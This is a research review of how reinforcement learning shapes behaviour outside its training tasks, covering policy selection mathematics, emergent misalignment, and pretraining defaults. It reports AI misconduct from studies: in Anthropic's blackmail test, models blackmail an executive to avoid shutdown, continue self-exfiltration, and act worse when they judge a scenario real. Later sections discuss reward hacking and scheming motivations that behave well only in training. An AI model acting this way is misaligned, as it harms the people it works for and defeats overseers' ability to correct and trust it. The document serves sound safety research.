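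The starting model also determines which of several equally good responses on the suite training favours, even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves this for pass-or-fail grades, under some simplifying conditions. Policy-gradient training, which includes group relative policy optimisation, converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that always pass. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a response it rarely gives rarely earns a reward, so training mostly strengthens passing responses that were already fairly common. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to learning from the model's own attempts, not to the penalty.

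The theorem is about responses to the training task, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a model's responses move on that task also predicts how much it forgets about other tasks. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. How far its answers on digits had moved from the start of this further training accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In language models the figure was 71 percent. The worked example suggests a reason, since for a fixed overlap a bigger change in chat means a bigger change in agentic tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanistic explanation.

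When several policies would earn the same reward, ease of learning also affects which one training produces. Suppose the chat vector has two components, 0.98 for threatening vocabulary and 0.2 for actual harm to someone. Training raises each weight in proportion to its component, so when the chat log-odds reach 4, the weights are 3.92 and 0.8. Vocabulary gets most of the weight because it is the stronger signal in chat. A policy with a weight of 20 on harm and none on vocabulary would score just as well in chat. But in an inbox where someone could be harmed and nobody uses threatening words, with a feature vector of (0, 1), the trained policy behaves well 69 percent of the time and the other policy almost always does. The K2 Team suspected that its model relied on vocabulary in a similar way.

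Similarity is harder to reason about once a network forms its own features. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in their 144 situations, each described by two numbers, the value of the task and the importance of the rule. People never rewarded the task when the rule was important. Otherwise, they rewarded it more often as its value increased. Neither number went above 3 in training. The researchers then held the rule's importance at 2.5, well within the range where people never reward the task, and raised the task's value to 6.

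Within the trained range, the networks trained by reward followed the rule every time. But at a task value of 6, they broke it with probability 0.83 if they had learned only from their latest experience and 0.69 if they had also replayed their whole history. They had probably generalized from situations where valuable tasks did justify breaking the rule. Networks trained on the same situations to predict which choice people would reward broke the rule with probability only 0.08 or 0.09. Giving one of these networks an extra input that marked the region where the rule always holds raised its probability of breaking the rule from 0.08 to 0.43.

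These networks are tiny, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. The experiment does show that the training method affects how a network generalizes.

### Why the overlap is hard to know in advance

For a real network, the closest counterpart to f(x) is the gradient of its output on x, a list of billions of numbers that describes how each parameter affects that output. Tomihari shows that one small update changes the output on any prompt by a sum of contributions, one from each training attempt. Each contribution depends on the attempt's reward and on how similar its prompt is to the prompt in question, as measured by the empirical neural tangent kernel. A suite with thousands of tasks therefore affects behaviour in the inbox through thousands of contributions, some of which may cancel others.

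Part of this similarity is easy to measure because it depends only on the features in the network's last layer. Tomihari compared these features across different samples in two models of about 3 billion parameters. Their cosine (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) averaged 0.606 in one model and 0.656 in the other, and even the smallest values were positive. Tomihari also shows that this part of the similarity mainly makes the tokens from a successful attempt more likely, whatever the context. Finer distinctions between situations depend on the rest of the network, so the positive values don't imply that training on anything helps with everything.

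Comparing full gradients gives very different results. *MorphAct* (2026) measured them for 65 robot tasks in the part of a model that processes images and language. The average cosine between gradients from different tasks was about 0.001, and 890 of the 2,080 pairs had a negative cosine. Noise explains some of this, since even two batches from the same task had an average cosine of only 0.010, and the cosine was negative for 11 of the 65 tasks. A single update also had little effect on other tasks, increasing the error on another task by 0.80 percent in the worst case. But a reinforcement learning run makes many updates, so the effects of a small overlap of unknown sign can add up.

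The overlap can also change during training as the network's features change, though it is unclear how much this matters. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) found across 14 language tasks that fine-tuning with a suitable prompt often behaves as if the features were fixed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that the similarities stay nearly constant in very wide networks with small learning rates but can change otherwise. An overlap measured before training might therefore be a fair guide to a short run, but there is less reason to trust it over a long run that teaches the model new ways of working.

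A single number for transfer may be too simple, because it makes transfer from chat to agentic tasks in the worked example exactly as strong as transfer in the other direction. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small policies that adjust a language model's internal features while it answers. A policy trained on general-knowledge questions lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 10.31 points, while one trained on the mathematics changed general-knowledge accuracy by only 0.18 points. These policies steered a fixed model, so the result may not hold when the model itself is retrained.

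Researchers have tried to predict transfer in studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on many unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the fine-tuning, could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Some of the information about transfer is therefore available in advance, but developers may not think to check the properties that matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The cure turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A developer comparing the inbox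 with the chats would probably consider who might be harmed but overlook the length of the replies.

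## Falling back on what pretraining taught

When reinforcement learning doesn't change how a model behaves in some situation, the model may fall back on its pretrained default, which is how it tends to behave there because of the text it learned to predict. In the best-documented case of a developer blaming a failure on this default, Anthropic's Claude 4 models committed blackmail in a fictional office.

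### The blackmail test

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. The model plays Alex, an AI that reads a company's email and can send messages without anyone's approval. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, gives it the main goal of serving American interests. Alex then learns from the emails that the company is moving to a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle, will shut Alex down that day and install a replacement with the opposite goals. Alex also learns that Kyle is having an affair, but nobody tells it to threaten anyone.

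The researchers wrote the emails so that nothing except blackmail seemed likely to work. Colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, the board is out of reach, and Kyle's possible successors agree with the plan. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96 times, GPT-4.1 80 times and Claude Sonnet 4 79 times, but GPT-4o only 15 times. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

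The models seemed able to recognise blackmail. In a typical case, a Claude model reasoned that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

The scenario is artificial, and Anthropic points out that putting all the important facts next to each other may push a model to use every one of them. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

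### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for coding and other abilities might have taught a habit that carried over to the office setting. Or safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough only while people mostly used the models for chat.

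In the system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' safety tests, Anthropic describes two other gaps. Early versions of Opus 4 obeyed system prompts to do plainly harmful things, such as shop for stolen identities. The developers found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts, though they doubt that this was the only cause. Opus 4 would also usually continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if told in the prompt that the escape had already begun. Ordinary training had not substantially penalised this.

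These findings support the claim that the safety suite had gaps, but not the claim that pretraining determined what the model did in them. Kutasov and colleagues are more tentative about the second claim, and "hypothesize" that a model tends to revert to its pretrained default where safety training doesn't cover enough. In their account, the model treats the office prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story might.

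### What more safety training did

If safety training had rewarded blackmail, more of that training should have produced more blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their training on a smaller model, concentrating on safety data. Misconduct in the test instead fell slightly and levelled off early.

Four versions of a small model also went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Three had first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and the fourth was a baseline without that training. The versions that started better behaved kept their lead throughout, though the baseline improved too.

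This is good evidence against the first explanation, although the models were smaller than Opus 4 and the second experiment used only some of Anthropic's safety tasks. The worked example with chat and agentic tasks would also predict the small early improvement if the overlap between them were positive but low. Once nearly all of the model's chats score well, its conduct in the office stops improving too.

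### Training for other skills

Kutasov and colleagues take the same results as evidence against the second explanation, but the experiments barely test it. Both experiments concentrated on safety tasks, whereas under the second explanation the problem comes from training for other abilities.

Misconduct learned on training tasks can spread to other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models trained on coding tasks with loopholes later sabotaged safety research. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Afterwards, it took harmful actions slightly more often in the agentic misalignment evaluation.

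A comparison between Claude models suggests that cheating was not the main cause of the blackmail. According to the system card, Opus 4 showed less behaviour related to reward hacking than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Yet in a version of the test where the replacement had the same goals as the model, Sonnet 3.7 used blackmail in 1 run out of 100 and Opus 4 in 86. If a habit of cheating had carried over to the office scenario, one would expect Sonnet 3.7 to use blackmail more often than Opus 4.

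The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in many ways and the researchers had adjusted the scenario specifically to provoke Opus 4 and one older model. Also, if Sonnet 3.7's safety training consisted mostly of chats too, a gap in that training alone does not explain why it behaved so much better.

### A different name

In a related test, Kutasov and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research and varied the AI's name. Misconduct was much more common when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it was still quite common under the name Claude.

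They suggest that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character, and that a different name drew the model away from that character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model behaves.

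As one piece of evidence for their theory, Marks and colleagues started Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how any reward could have taught it. They say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

The name test is consistent with the gap explanation but doesn't rule out the second one. Suppose coding practice taught the model to pursue its goals ruthlessly, while safety training taught it to hold back when playing Claude. Changing the name would then increase misconduct in the same way, even if pretraining had nothing to do with it.

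### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Next, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the default. They trained a base model, one that had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution. A language model wrote the stories, which were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general chat transcripts and compared it with one that had not been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

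Training a model on text about AIs can therefore change how it behaves in the office without any new reward. This does not show that text from earlier training caused the blackmail, because good stories might counteract bad behaviour from any source. The comparison also lacked a model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction, and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

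The results for models that skipped the documents are stronger evidence about the cause. In these experiments, a model trained only with pretraining and fine-tuning on general transcripts resorted to blackmail more than 60 percent of the time. It had received no reinforcement learning of its own, so the behaviour did not require a faulty safety reward or practice at coding tasks. However, the transcripts came from one of Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs, so the model might have picked up some habits by imitating the model that wrote them. The high rate before reinforcement learning also does not rule out that training for other skills made Claude 4 worse.

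### Changing the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of pretraining more directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the pretraining text about AI. They gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown.

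| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 percent of the text. They described AIs in scenarios similar to those in the main questions, so the last column is the better test of whether the lesson carried over to new scenarios. The good documents had a large effect in that column, and the bad ones had none.

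All four models were then fine-tuned on the same example conversations and pairs of better and worse replies. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The safety examples in this fine-tuning dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking, which left a gap similar to the one at Anthropic.

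After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This does not fit the simple account in which pretraining defaults persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. They trained only one model per condition, without reinforcement learning, and tested only multiple-choice answers. Their results show that text about AI can shape a model's default behaviour, but they do not show that such text led Claude 4 to blackmail anyone.

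A model can also repeat specific details from its pretraining text. Opus 4's pretraining data accidentally included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment, without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, the chicken company invented for that experiment, mostly when a prompt copied the experiment's unusual formatting or asked about animal welfare. Anthropic looked for wider effects on the model's behaviour and concluded that they were very unlikely.

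### Fiction or reality

It is less clear that the model treats the office as a story. In one version of the test, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model resorted to blackmail 55.1 percent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was in an evaluation.

If the model had misbehaved because it thought the emails were fiction, one might expect it to blackmail more often when it recognised that the scenario was artificial. One could reply that a model playing a character well would treat the story's events as real, as the character does, but a theory that fits either result gets little support from this one. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

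### How long a better default lasts

Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such gains may last when later training does not reward the opposite behaviour. They taught gpt-oss-20b a short constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The model readily learned to break them, though some of its good conduct survived on tasks unlike those it was rewarded on.

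Their constitution training had not improved conduct in the agentic misalignment evaluation to begin with. Two of the three versions they trained took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Their constitution included a rule to favour America, which is also the goal that Anthropic's blackmail scenario gives the model, so this may not be a fair test of documents about good conduct in general.

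Even later training on harmless data can undo the gains. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) took two alignment-trained versions of the open model Qwen3-32B and trained them further on unrelated, benign data. Their scores on a science test recovered, but misconduct in the agentic evaluation rose back towards its original level. Nothing in the new data encouraged misconduct, so this looks like a return to a default, though the experiment used a single run. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed and cites one group that found the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model is later trained to reason.

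### A cleaner experiment

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to vary three things independently: the text about AI in pretraining, whether the safety tasks involve tools, and whether the model also receives reinforcement learning on coding and other skills. Two settings of each would give eight kinds of model. The researchers would train several models of each kind, using different random seeds, and run the blackmail test after every training stage, keeping the AI's name the same throughout.

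If safety training rewards the behaviour, blackmail should rise during safety training, even in models that never practise coding. If other training spreads it, blackmail should rise during the coding stage. If the gap explanation is right, the rate should depend on the pretraining text from the start, and safety chats without tools should change it little. Safety tasks with tools should then reduce it much further, but that result alone would prove little, since such tasks could suppress a bad habit from any source. More than one explanation could be true, and comparing the eight kinds of model would then show roughly how much each contributes.

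The amount of computing required is an obstacle. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor made for AI, and none was capable enough for a realistic test with tools. But they found that adding documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Researchers could therefore take one stronger pretrained model and vary the text used at the end of its training. That would take much less computing, but it could not show how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on the original stories about AI.

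## Choosing among policies that differ off the suite

A model rarely has just one default behaviour. In the blackmail test, for example, GPT-4o used blackmail in some runs and not in others. Suppose each way of behaving in the office goes with a particular way of doing the training tasks. Rewarding one way of doing those tasks would then also make its office counterpart more common, so training could change how often the model blackmails without including any office tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues call this policy selection. They work out its mathematics for an idealised model and build small language models in which it happens.

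### Policies and their weights

The idealised model contains N fixed policies, π₁ to π_N. For each prompt x, it picks policy i with probability w_i and then responds as that policy would:

$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$

Some of these policies may be conditional, behaving differently on different kinds of task. The weights are the same for every prompt, and training can change them but not the policies.

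Each weight depends on an adjustable number η_i, called its logit, through the softmax formula:

$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$

Let r_i be the average reward that policy i earns on the suite, so that the whole model earns R̄ = Σ w_i r_i. Raising η_i slightly increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and reduces every other weight w_j at the rate w_i w_j. The effect on the model's average reward is therefore

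$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \eta_i} = w_i(1 - w_i)\, r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j r_j = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$

Training moves each logit at this rate. As with a single response in the lookup table, a policy's logit rises if its reward is above average. It rises faster if the policy is already common, because the policy then produces more of the attempts that training rewards. The formula does not include the policy's behaviour outside the suite.

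Take three policies with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two each pass 60 percent of the suite's tasks and the third passes none, so their rewards are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and the average is 0.36. The logits change at these rates:

- first policy: 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.36) = 0.096
- second policy: 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.36) = 0.048
- third policy: 0.4 × (0 − 0.36) = −0.144

The first two policies do equally well on the suite, but the first gains twice as fast because it started out twice as common. If the first would exploit the rival's price in the inbox and the second would report it, training on the suite makes the exploiting policy more dominant.

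Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this holds generally when training follows the gradient in very small steps and the policies don't all earn the same reward. The first part of their proposition, concentration, is that the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward falls towards zero. The second part, amplification, is that if two policies share the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps rising.

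Their proof of amplification uses the reciprocals v_i = e^(−η_i), which get smaller as a policy gains. For two policies with equal rewards, the difference between the reciprocals never changes. If that difference is c, the ratio of the weights is

$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_1}$

and it rises because v₁ shrinks throughout training.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the rarer of two tied policies keeps some share in the end. In this idealised model it does not. The rates always add up to zero, as they do in the example, so the product of all the reciprocals stays constant. The losing policies' reciprocals grow without limit, so at least one winner's reciprocal must shrink to zero. Because the differences between the winners' reciprocals are fixed, only the smallest can reach zero, and it belongs to the winner that started out most common.

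| Stage in the example | First policy | Second policy | Third policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.36 |
| Early | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0.55 |
| Later | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.59 |
| Much later | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.60 |

The average reward hardly changes between the last two rows, but the second policy loses most of its remaining share. A developer watching only the reward would think training had finished.

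Amplification also depends on the training method. Plain gradient ascent exaggerates the starting difference between tied policies, but natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by its effect on the probabilities rather than the logits, keeps them in their starting ratio, in this case 2 to 1. The ideal solution under a KL penalty also preserves this ratio. Practical methods for language models match none of these idealisations exactly.

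### Alice and Bob

To test whether a language model would behave like this, Barzdukas and colleagues first built one that resembled a mixture. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions, identical except for a label at the top, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

They then invented two policies. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B by giving 0 as the answer, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the policy's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]". They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to respond as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The 1,500 training examples covered 375 questions, each under both labels and with both policies.

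The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whichever name the model gave. By the end, the model almost always called itself Alice. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to call itself Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to 0.

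The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. The original Gemma model scored 65.1 percent on the same test, close to the trained model's score under label A.

Doubling the share of Alice responses should roughly double accuracy under label A, but accuracy rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues traced this discrepancy to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They had measured accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always produces its most probable next token, so even a slight preference for one name decides the whole answer. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy doubled as expected, from 0.30 to 0.60.

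The starting score of 0.40 at temperature 0 also suggests that the model was not a perfect mixture. If its slight preferences were unrelated to the labels, it would have picked the refusing policy about half the time and scored closer to 0.32. It probably leaned a little towards Alice under label A and towards Bob under label B.

### Other models and other markers

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models and different kinds of policy. Each entry in the table gives accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

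| Version | Trained tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, as above | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0 |
| Wrong letter in place of a refusal | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Reading questions trained, science questions not, no labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0 |
| Reasoning language in place of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

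In the wrong-letter version, the unhelpful policy gives the letter after the correct one, which it can do reliably only if it knows the correct answer. The remaining 15 percent accuracy is about what one would expect from a model that sometimes gets the answer wrong and then gives the next letter, which happens to be correct.

In the version without labels, one policy answers science questions and refuses reading questions, and the other does the opposite. This shows that the model can tell kinds of task apart by their content. Real tasks also differ in content, so this version is somewhat closer to ordinary training.

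In the last version, the policies have no names. One reasons in English and answers only under label A, while the other reasons in Chinese and answers only under label B. The researchers rewarded correct answers under label B, regardless of the reasoning language. The share of responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 42 to 97 percent under label B and from 40 to 95 percent under label A, where the model received no training.

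These figures provide a check on how well the idea of fixed policies fits. Before reinforcement learning, the Chinese-reasoning policy answered 88 percent of label B questions correctly. If training changed only how often the model used that policy, accuracy under label B should rise from about 37 percent (42 percent of 88) to about 85 percent (97 percent of 88). The measured figures were 38 and 87. Under label A, where the English-reasoning policy was 90 percent accurate, the same calculation gives a fall from 54 to about 5 percent. The measured fall was from 55 to 11, with a standard deviation of 6 points across three runs. Almost all of the change therefore came from how often the model used each policy.

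The choice of language has an overlap of nearly 1 between the two labels, in the sense used in the earlier example with chat and agentic tasks. Strong transfer causes harm here because each language is right under only one label.

### Twenty policies

A task suite usually covers several kinds of task and leaves out several others. To imitate this, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels, A to F, and built a policy for each of the 20 possible sets of three. The ADF policy, for example, answers under A, D and F and refuses under B, C and E. After supervised fine-tuning on 13,506 examples, the model spread its responses across the 20 policies, and none dominated.

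The researchers then trained the model on 4,800 questions labelled A, D or F. Only ADF answers under all three labels. If a policy is right 60 percent of the time when it answers, ADF earns an average reward of 0.6 on this suite. The nine policies that share two of its labels earn 0.4, the nine that share one label earn 0.2, and BCE earns nothing. As concentration implies, ADF's share of responses rose to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy reached about 60 percent under A, D and F and fell to 0 under B, C and E.

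Before training, the model could answer questions with any of the six labels, depending on which policy it expressed. Training on half of the labels in effect taught it which half its developer was testing. Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a deceptive model that behaves well wherever it expects training and pursues other aims elsewhere. Reinforcement learning might give such a model a more precise idea of what training looks like. Their own model reproduces only the outward pattern and does not plan or deceive.

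### Adding a policy that answers everywhere

The researchers built these mixtures by hand and included no policy that answers under every label. Any policy that did well in training therefore had to refuse under other labels, so the fall to zero followed from how the mixtures were built. An ordinary language model answers science questions whatever their label, so it would surely have the general policy that these mixtures lack.

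Suppose the two-policy model also had a third policy, Carol, who answers under both labels. On a suite of label A questions, Alice and Carol each earn 0.6 and Bob earns nothing. Starting with Alice at 0.4, Carol at 0.2 and Bob at 0.4 reproduces the worked example, in which Bob disappears and Alice gradually crowds out Carol. Accuracy under label B starts at 36 percent, from Bob and Carol together, and falls towards zero. If Carol instead starts at 0.4 and Alice at 0.2, with the same rewards, accuracy under label B starts at 48 percent and rises towards 60.

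The result changes if even 1 percent of the suite's questions come from label B. Alice then earns 0.594 while Carol still earns 0.6, so Carol alone has the highest reward and must eventually win. But Alice is twice as common, so at first she gains almost twice as fast. Once Bob is gone, Carol's advantage is only 0.006, and the run may well end before she catches up. Training on mazes with the cheese outside its usual corner in only a few percent of levels ran into the same problem.

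A general policy would have a bigger advantage in the six-label version. When the suite contains only A, D and F, the general policy ties with ADF. If the two start out equally likely, each ends up producing half the responses, so accuracy on the untrained labels is 30 percent. Adding label B to the suite, in equal proportion, breaks the tie, because the general policy still earns 0.6 but no policy limited to three labels can earn more than 0.45. Adding one kind of task is therefore enough to favour good behaviour on C and E as well, even though both are still missing from the suite.

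The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can destroy performance on tasks outside the suite, even without scheming, while the skill remains. They provide little evidence about how often this happens, which depends on whether a general policy is present, how common it is, and whether anything in the suite separates it from narrower ones.

We might expect general policies to be common, because a rule that works on many tasks earns reward on more of them than a rule specific to one task. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that training on a mix of objectives can still produce conditional policies, depending on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same internal machinery. Chats and office tasks are very easy to tell apart, so a model trained on both could learn a different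 policy for each.

### How the start shapes the result

The idealised model leaves out chance, but real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. Geodesic, a research group, simulated this with three actions, two of them tied for the highest reward. Even when the tied actions started out equally likely, individual runs ended up favouring one or the other, because an action that came up more often in the first few updates became more likely to come up again. The outcomes varied less with more attempts per update and smaller step sizes.

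Starting weights also matter when rewards are unequal. In another simulation, honest work succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and cheating always succeeds, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. If honest work starts at 20 percent of attempts, cheating at 2 percent and failure at 78 percent, the formula above gives a rate of increase of 0.124 for honest work's logit and only 0.016 for cheating's. But once honest work reaches 96 percent and cheating 3 percent, cheating's logit rises about three times as fast, because honest work's reward is now barely above the average. In this model, a good start delays cheating but doesn't prevent it if training goes on long enough. In some of Geodesic's simulated runs, cheating also came up early by chance and took over, although the starting weights would otherwise have kept it from doing so before the run ended.

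The group's third simulation has two patterns of thought that complete training tasks equally often but for different reasons. One aims to help, while the other acts for a different reason and fails to complete tasks outside training. Runs that begin with different proportions of the two look identical during training. They differ only on new tasks, where only the run that began with more of the helpful pattern does well.

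Some evidence suggests that language models depend on their starting mix in similar ways. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, so they could trace each style of answer to its source. Two of the sources contained solutions written in different styles of code, and a third contained solutions in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning on school mathematics questions, the models came to give nearly every answer in a single style, usually within the first pass through the questions.

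The most accurate style usually came to dominate the model's answers, even if it was not the most common at the start. In one model with 150 million parameters, a style that began at 28 percent of answers overtook one that began at 62 percent. Doubling the amount of the initially more common style in pretraining left the starting proportions similar, but that style then dominated, and the final model scored lower because the style was less accurate. This result conflicts with concentration, at least over the length of the run, and shows that the starting proportions alone do not predict which style will dominate.

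Model size also affected which style won. A model with 1 billion parameters came to favour ordinary language, while a smaller one pretrained on the same three sources favoured code. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the losing styles. But the styles were different ways to solve the same problems, and Zhao and colleagues did not set out to test whether the winning style led to different behaviour in other settings.

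### Motivations as policies

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply similar reasoning to what an AI is trying to achieve. They consider cognitive patterns rather than whole policies. These patterns are computations inside a model that influence what it does, and a pattern may be active only in certain contexts. Training selects for a pattern if the actions it produces cause it to be strengthened, for instance by earning reward.

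Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation, or an "X-seeker", if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some outcome X. The definition covers anything from long-term power to closing a bracket in code, and does not require a model to have a coherent goal. Three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. The first seeks reward itself or something closely tied to it. The second, which they call scheming, seeks a distant goal and behaves well in training to gain the influence needed to achieve it. The third is a combination of narrower motivations that happen to cover every training task.

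Models with any of these motivations could act identically throughout training. Afterwards, a scheming model would probably try to gain power, while one with a patchwork of motivations might behave much as before or do something unpredictable. The motivation the developer intended may not earn the highest reward. For example, if the grader contains a faulty test, a model motivated only to write correct code scores lower than one that will also satisfy the faulty test.

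Since reward cannot distinguish between motivations that earn the same reward, Mallen and Shlegeris also consider implicit priors, their term for everything else that makes one motivation more likely than another. These include pretraining, simplicity, how quickly a model can reason from a motivation to an action, and the number of possible goals of a given kind. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the whole process to Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a prior belief.

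The comparison with Bayesian updating is exact under natural gradient ascent. A policy with reward r_i then has a weight at time t proportional to its starting weight times e^(r_i t), which is Bayes' rule with the starting weight as the prior and e^(r_i t) as the likelihood. Policies with equal reward therefore keep their starting ratio. Under plain gradient ascent, that ratio shifts further towards the policy that started with more weight, so the prior matters more than the comparison suggests.

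Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of this model. Their mechanism is much simpler because its policies are fixed and known in advance, while nobody has a list of the motivations in a real network. Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that their approach would help little if each training step depended heavily on the ones before. For example, a model punished early for a crude form of cheating might never try a subtle form that would have earned more reward. Geodesic's simulations and the results of Zhao and colleagues partly support this worry.

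A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, puts more weight on two omissions. A capable model may reflect on its aims and change them, and models that share memory or messages may pass on habits as human cultures do. Neither process needs a reward. The post suggests that reflection might even be the main influence on what AIs want, in which case selection in training would explain only the starting point.

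### Selection in more ordinary training

Two assumptions of the idealised model are doubtful for real language models: that the weights are the same for every prompt, and that training leaves the policies unchanged.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested both. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in an invented notation. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards through the steps, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the result, which suits the second.

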